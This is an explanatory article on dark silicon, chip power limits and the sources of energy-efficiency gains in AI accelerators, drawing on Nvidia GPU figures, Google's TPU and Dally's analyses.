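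Power caused only part of the shortfall, and the group named limited parallelism as the main cause. When they raised the power budget from 125 to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still ran no more than ten times faster, because too little of their work could run in parallel. When they assumed that 99% of each program could run in parallel, most programs ran about 15 times faster at 125 watts. At 8 nm, the best single design for the whole collection had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90% of its speedup. Some of the silicon that the group counted as dark would therefore have stayed off even with unlimited cooling, because it had no useful work to do.

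"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" also modeled ray tracing, a way of drawing images in which the calculations hardly depend on one another. The best chip for it at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. The matrix multiplications that take up most of an AI chip's time are similarly easy to divide, so the ray-tracing result is probably a better guide to AI chips than the PARSEC average.

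Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar disputed the forecast within months in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not recommend building chips with dark areas either, and thought smaller chips more likely. In a 2013 interview with the research institute MIRI, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh acknowledged that some people found the conclusions too pessimistic, but said that early measurements had come out worse than the projections.

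### Four responses

Taylor's talk sorted the possible reactions into four groups, which he called the "four horsemen": smaller chips, dimmer chips, specialized circuits and new devices.

Taylor doubted that many companies would leave out the transistors they could not power and sell smaller chips. Smaller chips had always been cheaper, and companies had kept building large ones anyway. A competitor who finds a use for the extra area will have the better product. The savings also get smaller with each generation. If a chip contains $10 of silicon and sells for $200, the next shrink saves $5 and the one after it $2.50, while packaging, testing and marketing cost as much as before. A smaller chip that uses the same power also produces more heat per square millimetre. Taylor expected companies to shrink chips mainly in products with thin margins or no competition.

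There is an environmental argument for smaller chips, however. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) points out that manufacturing emissions per square millimetre rise with each new process. A chip that stays the same size by adding circuits that are mostly off therefore has a much larger manufacturing footprint.

A dim chip uses all its area, but slowly or only in bursts. One way to do this is to run many cores slowly at a lower supply voltage, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar suggested in 2006. *Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon* (2017) compared six commercial processes and found the lowest energy per task at supply voltages just above the threshold. Chips were about four times as energy-efficient at these voltages, even after allowing for the overhead of dividing the work among more cores. Taylor cautioned that a circuit near its threshold loses proportionally more speed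 than it saves energy, so the approach only suits work that divides well among many cores.

Dimming in time works because a chip takes a while to heat up. Intel's Turbo Boost lets a cool processor briefly exceed its sustainable power. Taylor mentioned that ARM's A15, a phone processor core, could run at full speed for ten seconds at most.

Designers can fill the dark area with many specialized circuits, called accelerators, and turn on only the ones that suit the task. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed this in 2010. Taylor's *A Landscape of the New Dark Silicon Design Regime* describes such techniques as ones that "spend" area to "buy" energy efficiency. On his UC San Diego page, Taylor writes that his group predicted the number of accelerators per chip would grow fast and that this came true in Apple's iPhone processors. He cites a study by David Brooks's team at Harvard.

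Taylor's last group was new devices that would replace the ordinary silicon transistor. He called it the "deus ex machina" because the solution would come from outside. He counted FinFETs and high-k insulators as one-time improvements. Tunnel transistors and tiny mechanical relays could in principle beat the 60 millivolt limit, but he thought none was ready in 2012. Esmaeilzadeh told MIRI a year later that he had seen nothing ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing. TSMC's newest process still makes silicon transistors.

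Companies therefore combined dimming with specialization. Modern phone and laptop chips have slow cores, fast cores, a GPU, video circuits and an AI accelerator, and rarely use them all at once. Designers also returned to smaller dies, called chiplets, and combined several in one package to make a processor. In Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*, engineers explain that a chiplet design can leave out a block that a customer does not need, whereas a single large chip would include it but keep it switched off.

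Phones also got larger power budgets. Rob Aitken of ARM told the magazine that mobile chips draw more power than they did 15 years earlier, thanks to better batteries and more surface to spread the heat. The 2011 study and the derivation of the utilization wall had both held the power budget constant.

### Nvidia's power budgets from 2012 to 2022

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs show what happens when customers will pay for more power and cooling. The table gives each product's rated power divided by its chip area. The K20X figures are from NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* and TechPowerUp, and those for the P100 and V100 are from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*. The A100 and H100 areas are from TechPowerUp, and their other figures are from Zhang's *H100 white paper*.

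| GPU | Process | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Rated power (watts) | Watts per mm² | Watts per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 28 nm | 7.1 | 561 | 235 | 0.42 | 33 |
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 300 | 0.49 | 20 |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 300 | 0.37 | 14 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 400 | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 80 | 814 | 700 | 0.86 | 8.8 |

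The rated power includes the memory next to the chip, so the figures for the chip alone are somewhat lower. Nvidia kept power density between about 0.4 and 0.5 watts per square millimetre until 2020, then nearly doubled it with the H100. At the K20X's power density, an H100 would be limited to about 340 watts, and Nvidia would have to switch off or slow down roughly half of the circuits that now run.

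Better cooling allowed chips to use more power. With a 50-degree difference between the silicon and the air, a 235-watt chip needs a thermal resistance of about 0.21 degrees per watt, and a 700-watt chip needs 0.07. Reaching 0.07 takes larger heat sinks, much more airflow or liquid cooling. According to Taylor's slides, a desktop computer in 2004 could not get rid of more than 100 watts without great expense. A data centre can justify that expense for a rack of costly GPUs, but a desktop's owner usually can't.

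Better cooling accounts for only part of the result. From the K20X to the H100, transistor density rose about 7.8 times, an S of 2.8, and the rated clock speed rose 2.4 times, from 0.73 to 1.78 gigahertz. With the voltage unchanged, power density would have risen by 2.8 × 2.4, or almost seven times, but it only doubled. The drop in supply voltage from about 1.0 to 0.8 volts in the industry roadmap explains a factor of about 1.6 of the difference. Some of the rest probably reflects how Nvidia rates its chips, since the H100's 1.78 gigahertz is a peak that it need not hold under a heavy load.

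Memory, which switches rarely, also takes up more of the chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 1.5 megabytes of shared cache on the K40, which has the same chip as the K20X, and 50 megabytes on the H100. Large caches are a mild form of dark silicon, and they save energy by avoiding accesses to memory outside the chip.

GPUs also run far below the clock speeds in the optimistic 2011 forecast, which assumed that the paper's example laptop core would reach 11.8 gigahertz at 8 nm. The A100, made at 7 nm, peaks at 1.41 gigahertz, slightly less than the V100 before it. Nvidia used the new process mostly to add transistors, 2.6 times as many, and raised the power by only a third. Dimming on this scale works because AI programs can use thousands of slow arithmetic units at once.

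The conservative forecast was more accurate about the transistors themselves. It predicted 8 nm chips in 2018, the year TSMC began volume production at 7 nm, and clock speeds only 34% higher than in 2008, or about 4.3 gigahertz for a fast desktop processor. The fastest desktop processors exceed that speed, but only by using more power. The forecast of a half-dark chip was much less accurate for accelerators, because their power limits rose well above 125 watts and their programs are more like ray tracing than PARSEC.

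However, power still limits many GPUs. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) reports measurements of ten GPUs running the software that filters particle collisions for the LHCb experiment at CERN. Two of them, Nvidia Ampere chips made on Samsung's 8 nm process, would have needed more than their rated power to run the software at full speed, so they ran at their power limit. They were also the least energy-efficient of the ten.

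Circuits in other GPUs sit idle because data does not arrive fast enough, which extra cooling does not fix. Nick Ni of AMD told Semiconductor Engineering that, for this reason, real neural networks often use less than 40% of an AI system's capacity.

Nvidia went back to a lower power density with the B200. It rates the chip at about 1,000 watts, and *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists its silicon area as about 1,600 mm², split between two dies. That is 0.63 watts per square millimetre, about a quarter less than the H100. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but uses 1.4 times the power, spread over twice the area, so each transistor gets about half as much power.

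### Whether slower density growth has eased the problem

Dark silicon appears when transistor density improves faster than efficiency. From N3E to N2, efficiency improved more than density, so power per square millimetre falls by 14 to 20% at the same clock speed. A chip that could run all its circuits on N3E can therefore run all of them on N2 with some power left over.

N2 leaves no logic dark, but that does not make it a better step than the earlier ones. The step from N16 to N7 raised power density by about 35%, so the old power budget could run only 74% of the new chip's logic, and the rest went dark. But the logic was three times as dense, so that 74% was still 2.2 times as much logic as the whole old chip had. An N2 chip does only 1.15 times as much work as a chip of the same size on the previous node at the same clock speed. The power shortage has eased because transistor density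 is growing more slowly.

Using all of N2's 25 to 30% power saving to run more circuits requires more area. The old power budget would run 1.33 to 1.43 times as many circuits, which at 1.15 times the density would need a chip 16 to 24% larger. The largest GPUs can't grow that much on a single die, because a lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² at a time and the H100 already takes up 814 mm². Designers can instead combine several dies, as Nvidia did with the B200, or raise the clock speed, which uses more energy per operation.

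These conclusions depend on TSMC's own figures. The density figure covers a typical mix of logic, memory and other circuits, but the hottest part of an accelerator is nearly all logic. If logic packs 1.2 times as tightly, as TSMC advertises for N2P, and saves the same 25 to 30% of power, its power density falls by only 10 to 16%. TSMC also chooses the speed at which it compares the two processes. A customer who runs at a higher voltage may save less, and the power used to move data on and off the chip does not scale with transistor power. A whole-chip average is also a poor guide to hot spots, which often set the limit.

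Stacking could bring the old problem back, because it packs more circuits under each square millimetre of surface without making a new kind of transistor. Venkatesh and colleagues warned about this in 2010. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) gives measurements for Huawei's Kirin 2026 processor, which folds its logic into two layers. Folding shortens the wires, and the chip's signal processor does the same work with 25% less power but in 40% less area, so its power density is 24% higher. The next version, for 2027, uses 47% less power than the flat design and has a lower power density, so a good enough design can avoid the increase.

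Cooler silicon also does little for a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity. A site with 10 megawatts for its GPUs can run about 14,000 H100s at full power, whether each chip spreads its heat over 800 mm² or twice that. Geoff Tate, chief executive of the chip company Flex Logix, told Semiconductor Engineering that most of the customers he saw ran out of power before they ran out of money. Such customers need more work per joule, and N2 alone raises that by at most about 43% at the same speed.

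## How specialized circuits do more work per joule

Specialization can raise the work done per joule much more than a new process node does, because a general-purpose processor spends only a few percent of its energy, and often far less, on a program's arithmetic. It spends most of the rest handling instructions and moving data.

The table shows the energy, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), that some basic operations use at 45 nm. Mark Horowitz of Stanford published these estimates in 2014, and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reproduces them in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

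| Operation at 45 nm | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small (8-kilobyte) memory on the chip | 5 |
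| Read 32 bits from memory outside the chip | 640 |

### Doing more work per instruction

Before a processor does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and read the numbers it applies to. In a GPU, these steps use about 30 picojoules at 45 nm, according to Dally. A multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, uses about 1.5 picojoules for 16-bit numbers. A GPU that performs one multiply-add per instruction therefore uses about 31.5 picojoules per operation, about 95% of it on overhead.

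Nvidia cut the overhead by putting more arithmetic into each instruction. It first added an instruction that performs four multiply-adds, which brought the energy down to 9 picojoules per multiply-add. The V100 GPU of 2017 introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiply-adds, so one instruction performs 64. The next generation added a similar instruction for 8×8 matrices of 8-bit integers.

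| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-add (pJ) | Overhead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add, 16-bit | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds, 16-bit | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 | 83% |
| 4×4 matrices, 16-bit | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 8×8 matrices, 8-bit integers | 512 | 160 | 30 | 0.37 | 16% |

The energy per multiply-add falls 14-fold from the first row to the third, with no change in the manufacturing process. These estimates assume that the overhead stays at 30 picojoules even when an instruction reads whole matrices.

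In a June 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%, so a chip that only multiplied matrices could save little more on instructions. Dally and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a dedicated chip such as Google's TPU could save at most 23% of the energy the V100 uses on 16-bit matrix multiplication, and 13% on the 8-bit integer version. This overhead lets programmers run new kinds of neural network on a GPU. Dally's example was DeepSeek's V3 language model, which changed one of the main steps in such models. A chip with the older method fixed in its circuits could not have adapted to the change.

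CPUs have much more overhead than GPUs. To run a single program quickly, a CPU predicts which instructions will come next, starts several of them out of order, and discards the work when a prediction is wrong. Dally put the energy a CPU uses to fetch and decode an instruction at about 100 times what a GPU uses. Measurements on phone processors are lower. Dally and colleagues give about 250 picojoules for an integer addition on ARM's A15 at 28 nm, of which the addition itself takes 0.063 picojoules. Course slides by DeHon (2017) list 200 to 450 picojoules for simple integer instructions on the A15, but only 50 to 80 on the A7, a simpler ARM core made on the same process. The factor of 100 probably applies to large desktop and server processors.

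Even a very simple CPU spends little of its energy on arithmetic. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008) measured an efficient processor for small devices and found that it spent 42% of its energy on supplying instructions, 28% on supplying data, 24% on its clock and control circuits, and 6% on arithmetic. Only 59% of that arithmetic was part of the computation itself, and the rest updated loop counters and calculated memory addresses. So about 3.5% of the energy went into useful arithmetic.

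Most of the instruction energy went into reading a cache, a small on-chip memory that holds recently used instructions. The group put a store for just 64 instructions next to the arithmetic units, along with tiny data stores. Reading each instruction bit then took 0.1 picojoules instead of 3.4. The resulting processor was 23 times as energy-efficient as the conventional one and used 1.5 to 3 times as much energy as fixed circuits for the same tasks.

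### Smaller numbers

Multiplying two numbers with half as many bits takes about a quarter of the energy, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and then adds up the results. Two 8-bit integers give 64 pairs of bits, and two 32-bit integers give 1,024, or 16 times as many. The energy figures in the first table are close to this ratio, with a 32-bit multiplication taking 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. The energy of adding, storing or moving a number grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

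A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Multiplying two of them means multiplying the mantissas and adding the exponents, so only the mantissa part follows the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy of a multiplication from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules, a factor of 3.4.

Neural networks can work with imprecise numbers because each output is a sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel. But they need a wider range of magnitudes than the standard 16-bit format can represent. For its second TPU, Google used BF16, a format that keeps the exponent of the 32-bit format and shortens the mantissa. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) explains that the chip still adds up the products in 32 bits, so Google's existing models gave the same results as before.

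A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those are whole numbers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of a third. A 4-bit floating-point format spaces its values more closely near zero, and in Dally's example its worst error is 13%. Clipping and per-vector scaling also help make 4-bit numbers accurate enough for many neural networks.

Suppose the weights in one layer of a network (the numbers it learns in training) range from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all lie close to zero. Rounding them to 16 values spread evenly over that range leaves gaps of about 0.1 between values. Clipping spreads the 16 values from −0.2 to 0.2 instead and moves every weight outside that range to the nearest end. This shrinks the gaps to about 0.025, which makes most weights more accurate but the few outliers much less so.

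The best clipping point, s, is the one that minimizes the average squared error:

J(s) = s² / (3 × 4^B) × P(|x| ≤ s) + E[(|x| − s)², counted only where |x| > s]

B is the number of bits, P is the share of weights within the range, and E is an average over all the weights. The first term is the rounding error. The gap between values is 2s/2^B, and errors spread evenly across a gap have an average square of the gap squared divided by 12. The second term is the clipping error.

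With 4 bits and no clipping, s is 0.8 and the error is 0.00083. Clipping at 0.2 cuts the rounding error to 0.00005. If one weight in a thousand is at 0.8, clipping adds an error of 0.6² × 0.001, or 0.00036, so the total error halves. If one weight in a hundred is at 0.8, clipping adds 0.0036, and the total is more than four times the error without clipping.

*Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training* (Sakr, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gave a method for finding the best s by repeated approximation that is fast enough to run for every array of numbers at every step of training. Their image-recognition and question-answering networks kept their accuracy at 4 to 6 bits. According to Dally, 4 bits with the best clipping have almost as small an average error as 6 bits without it.

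Chips usually store a layer's weights as low-precision numbers that share one scale factor, such as 0.025. *VS-Quant* (2021) introduced per-vector scaling, which gives each short run of numbers its own factor, so an outlier reduces precision only within its run. In NVFP4, the 4-bit format of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. Dally estimates that the technique is worth about one extra bit of precision. On an Nvidia test chip, the scaling circuits increased energy use by 0.8%.

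Training a network in 4 bits is harder than running a finished one, because training consists of many small changes to the weights. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on language models with 340 million to 7 billion weights. In one comparison, the best 4-bit method ended with a prediction error about 0.6% higher than 16-bit training. The gap was 0.9% for the method Nvidia's engineers published in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026), another comparison, covers medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

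### Skipping multiplications by zero

Developers can often set most of a trained network's weights to zero without losing accuracy, and multiplying by zero wastes energy. But when the zeros fall in random places, the hardware has to find the remaining weights and match each one with the right input. Dally's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022) notes that this extra work easily uses more energy than the skipped arithmetic saves. Two research chips he helped design for such networks, EIE and SCNN, gained only marginally once he counted the whole system.

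Nvidia's solution was to force the zeros into a regular pattern, with at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the scheme, which Nvidia introduced with the A100. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains the network normally.
2. In each group of four weights, the developer keeps the two furthest from zero and sets the others to zero. For example, (0.9, 0.02, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.9, 0, −0.5, 0).
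3. The developer trains the network a little longer so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones.
4. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.5, with a 2-bit label for the position of each. With 16-bit weights, this takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of 44%.
5. When four inputs arrive, such as (3, 1, 2, 4), the chip uses the labels to select the first and third. It then performs two multiplications, 0.9 × 3 and −0.5 × 2, instead of four.

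In this example the result is 1.7, while the original weights would have given 2.12. The extra training in step 3 is meant to correct such differences. The selection step adds little hardware because every group has the same size. The chip can process twice as many groups in the same time.

Developers get this gain only if they have pruned the model in this way. Dally's slides list the H100 at 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for ordinary matrices and 4 quadrillion for matrices that fit the pattern. The higher figure includes the multiplications the chip skips.

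### Keeping data close

Dally's rule of thumb is that fetching data takes ten times as much energy with each step away from the arithmetic units. At 45 nm, a multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, while reading a 32-bit word takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory nearby, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 500 or more from outside the chip.

A large on-chip memory consists of many small ones, so reading the data still takes about 5 picojoules. The other 45 picojoules go into sending the address across the chip and bringing the data back. Every millimetre of wire has a capacitance that the chip must charge and discharge. Dally and colleagues estimate that this takes about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre at 14 nm, so moving a 32-bit word 10 millimetres takes about 32 picojoules.

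Newer processes have cut the energy of arithmetic and memory by different amounts. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, summarizes a Google update of Horowitz's figures. From 45 nm to 7 nm, the average operation became 2.6 times as efficient. The efficiency of reading on-chip memory improved by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, while that of reading off-chip memory improved by a factor of 6.3.

Accelerators save energy by fetching a number once and using it many times. Matrix multiplication suits this because each input is multiplied by a whole row of weights. A systolic array does the multiplication with a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight, multiply and add.

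Suppose a two-by-two grid holds weights a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the outputs are a·x₁ + c·x₂ and b·x₁ + d·x₂.

1. On the first clock tick, x₁ enters the top left cell, which computes a·x₁. It passes x₁ to the right and the product down.
2. On the second tick, x₂ enters the bottom left cell, which adds c·x₂ and so finishes the first output. The top right cell computes b·x₁ and passes it down.
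3. On the third tick, the bottom right cell adds d·x₂, which finishes the second output.

A new pair of inputs can enter on every clock cycle. The chip reads each input from memory once, however wide the grid is, and the partial sums move from cell to cell without going back to memory.

By Dally's 45 nm figures, reading an 8-bit input from a large on-chip memory takes about 12.5 picojoules, while multiplying it and adding the result takes about 0.3. If the chip read the input again for every multiplication, reading would use about 40 times as much energy as arithmetic. When an array with 256 columns uses each input 256 times, reading takes about 0.05 picojoules per use. Passing values between neighbouring cells adds only a little energy because the wires are very short. Jouppi estimates that the array in Google's TPU reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per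 operation more than tenfold.

### The first TPU

Google began the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The chip was running in those data centres by 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's design and compares it with the processors it replaced.

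The chip's core was a systolic array of 256 × 256 cells, which performed 65,536 multiply-adds on 8-bit integers per clock tick. It only ran networks that had already been trained. An ordinary server sent it instructions of about a dozen kinds, and a single instruction could occupy the array for thousands of ticks. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, and memory for data took up 37%.

Google compared its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel server CPU on six of its own neural networks. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as either and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule. Better transistors cannot explain the gain, because the TPU and GPU were both made at 28 nm and the CPU was made on a newer 22 nm process.

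Some of the TPU's efficiency advantage over the K80 GPU came from number formats, because the K80 had no fast arithmetic for 8-bit integers. Google's response-time limits also hurt the K80, because a GPU runs best on large batches of requests and the limits forced it to work on small ones.

Four of the six networks used only a small part of the TPU's capacity. Loading a new set of 65,536 weights from off-chip memory took about 1,350 clock ticks, and the array processed one row of inputs per tick. To keep the array busy, the chip had to apply each set of weights to about 1,350 rows. The most heavily used networks applied each set to only about 200 rows, which limited the array to at most 15% of its peak speed. Image-recognition networks avoided this problem because they apply the same weights all over a picture. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled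 the TPU's achieved speed.

### From a general processor to a video encoder

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues measured how much energy each kind of specialization saves. They simulated a chip with four ordinary processors compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format, then specialized the processors step by step. They compared the results with a commercial-style chip that had fixed circuits for the same job and used 500 times less energy per frame than the original four-processor chip.

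H.264 compresses video mostly by finding, for each small block of a picture, the most similar block in an earlier frame. This search and a finer version of it took 92% of the energy. The calculations are subtractions and additions of 8-bit to 16-bit integers, which each take a fraction of a picojoule, while the processors used about 140 picojoules per instruction. Eliminating the energy spent fetching instructions would have raised efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would have cut energy use 20-fold, so larger savings required changing the arithmetic units themselves.

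The first set of changes resembled what CPUs and GPUs already do. One instruction worked on 8 to 18 numbers at once, each processor issued two or three instructions together, and new instructions combined common sequences of steps. These changes cut the energy per frame tenfold, but it was still 50 times that of the fixed chip. Even with more than ten operations per clock tick, about 90% of the energy went to overhead.

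The second set of changes was specific to H.264. For the block search, the group built a unit that compares 256 pairs of pixels in one clock cycle. The unit's own storage supplies all the pixels at once and can shift the whole picture by one position, so the processor doesn't have to reload pixels it has just used. Similar units handled the other stages. After these changes, the chip matched the fixed chip's speed and used 160 times less energy than at the start, which was within a factor of three of the fixed chip's energy use.

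The group conceded that some people would describe this as building a fixed chip inside a processor. Each stage needed two or three special units, designed by people who understood the algorithm in detail. But the processors could still run ordinary code, so a programmer could change the method later.

### How lower energy becomes higher speed

A chip with a fixed power budget can do twice as many operations per second if each takes half the energy, provided it has enough arithmetic units and the program can keep them busy.

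With 100 watts, a chip can perform 3.2 trillion multiply-adds per second at 31.5 picojoules each, or about 46 trillion at 2.2 picojoules each. At a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, the first rate needs about 3,200 multiply-add units and the second about 46,000. Clock speeds have hardly risen since Dennard scaling ended, so the extra speed has to come from more units working at the same time. There is room for them, because 46,000 of these 16-bit units would take up about 140 mm² at 45 nm, by the areas on Dally's slides.

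Darwin, a chip that Dally and colleagues designed for comparing gene sequences, shows the separate effects of specialization and parallelism. A CPU took 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules for one step of the comparison. A Darwin unit took one cycle and 3.1 picojoules, although it used a process three generations older. The calculation used only 0.3 picojoules of that, and one small memory access used the rest. Each unit was so small that 4,096 of them fitted on the chip, and they were busy 98.5% of the time. Specialization made each step 37 times as fast in clock cycles, and running the units in parallel multiplied that by about 4,000, for a total speedup of 150,000 times.

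### Programs that gain little

Specialization saves least when the arithmetic itself uses a lot of energy, because overhead is then a smaller share of the total. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit floating-point numbers, and Dally and colleagues give a figure of 5 picojoules for multiplying two of them at 14 nm, compared with 0.01 for an 8-bit addition. Hameed and colleagues estimate that a processor with ten floating-point units working in parallel is already close to the best possible efficiency for such programs.

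Programs whose steps depend on one another gain little from parallel hardware. The last stage of H.264 encoding packs the results into as few bits as possible, and each step needs the result of the one before. General parallel instructions made this stage only 1.1 times as fast. Custom circuits eventually made it 17 times as fast and cut its energy use eightfold, but the other stages improved much more. Because this stage used 1.7% of the energy at the start, leaving it unchanged would have limited the whole encoder to about 59 times its original efficiency, even if the other stages used no energy.

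Programs that use most of their energy on off-chip memory gain little from specialized hardware unless their algorithms change. Software for comparing long gene sequences usually spends most of its time on a filtering step, which reads memory at random, to avoid slow, detailed comparisons. Dally and colleagues calculated that specialized hardware would speed this software up only four or five times. They changed the method to do 1/200 as much filtering and 560 times as many detailed comparisons, which needed very few resources on their chip, and the program ran more than 200 times faster.

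Chatbots have a similar problem. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read all its weights for each token. If the chip is serving one user, it uses each weight in a single multiplication before reading the next. At 500 picojoules per 32-bit word, reading a 4-bit weight from memory outside the chip takes about 60 picojoules, hundreds of times the energy of multiplying by it. Serving 100 users together divides that energy among them, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to all their requests. But each user then waits longer for every token, and the chip still has to read each conversation's stored context separately.

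## What the gains of AI chips were made of

Dally has twice listed the causes of the speed gains in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and both times he attributed only a small part of the gains to manufacturing. According to his 2023 slides, the H100 performs about 1,000 times as many operations per second as the K20X did ten years earlier. In his 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he put the gain at 5,000 times over twelve years, up to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and its variants).

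| Source of the gain | 2023 list | In doublings | 2026 list | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | about 13 | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies in one GPU | | | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5,000 | 12.3 |

Dally gave no number for complex instructions in 2026, so the table's figure is the total gain divided by the other factors, 5,000 / (32 × 3 × 2 × 2). Because the factors multiply, they are easier to compare as numbers of doublings, which add up. In the 2023 list, number formats and complex instructions account for about three-quarters of the doublings, and the manufacturing process for about an eighth.

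The factor for two dies first appears with Blackwell. Dally conceded that counting the pair as one GPU was a bit of a cheat, and later in the talk he put the gain at "really 2,500".

Dally said that Nvidia got only about three times the performance per watt from going from 28 nm to 4 nm, though the move sounds like a sevenfold improvement. The host university, NUS (2026), quotes him as seeing "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself". Merritt gives the same account of the 2023 figures in *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, and names the trend after the company's chief executive.

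Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC and Samsung to make them, so crediting design for the gains also credits Nvidia. The figures are round, and Dally explained how he arrived at only some of them, but most can be checked against the chips' specifications.

### Peak speeds and smaller numbers

Both totals compare peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when every arithmetic unit is busy. They also compare different kinds of operation. The K20X's 3.94 trillion operations per second are on 32-bit numbers, while the H100's 4,000 trillion are on 8-bit numbers and include multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

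The table combines the transistor counts and power ratings given earlier with peak speeds from Dally's slides, the research group Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| | K20X (2012) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 7.1 | 80 | 208 | 29 times |
| Rated power (watts) | 235 | 700 | about 1,000 | 4.3 times |
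| Peak speed, smallest format, with sparsity | 3.94 (32-bit) | 4,000 (8-bit) | 18,000 (4-bit) | 4,600 times |
| The same without sparsity | 3.94 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2,300 times |
| The same, multiplied by bits per number | 126 | 16,000 | 36,000 | 290 times |
| Peak speed on ordinary 32-bit numbers | 3.94 | 67 | 62 | 16 times |

A faster version of Blackwell reaches about 20,000 trillion operations per second, which matches Dally's 5,000.

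The right row depends on the program. If a network gives equally good answers in 4 bits, a 4-bit multiplication is as useful as a 32-bit one, and the gain from smaller formats is real. If it needs 16 bits, the B200 performs about 2,200 trillion operations per second, 560 times as many as the K20X. The B200 has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X, but Nvidia used most of the added ones for other purposes, so a program that needs ordinary 32-bit numbers runs only 16 times as fast, and slightly slower than on an H100.

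The gains from number formats are also hard to separate from the gains from instructions. Dally justified the format factor by the fourfold energy saving from each halving of the bits. But the A100's speed only doubles with each halving, from 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4, according to Dally's slides for an ACM talk. In the 2026 talk he described the steps from 32 bits to 4 as gains of four, four and almost four, which would multiply to nearly 64, not 32.

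His energy estimates for 45 nm can be used to check the combined gain from number formats and instructions. A 32-bit floating-point multiply-add takes 4.6 picojoules, plus 30 for handling the instruction. An 8-bit multiply-add inside a large matrix instruction takes 0.37 picojoules in total. That is a reduction of about 93-fold, compared with 200-fold (16 × 12.5) in the 2023 list.

### Power and the supply of transistors

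Higher power use probably explains part of the difference. The H100's rated power is three times the K20X's, but the 2023 list does not include power among its four factors, which multiply to 1,000. Performance per watt rose only about 340-fold, so at least one of the factors must include speed gained by using more power.

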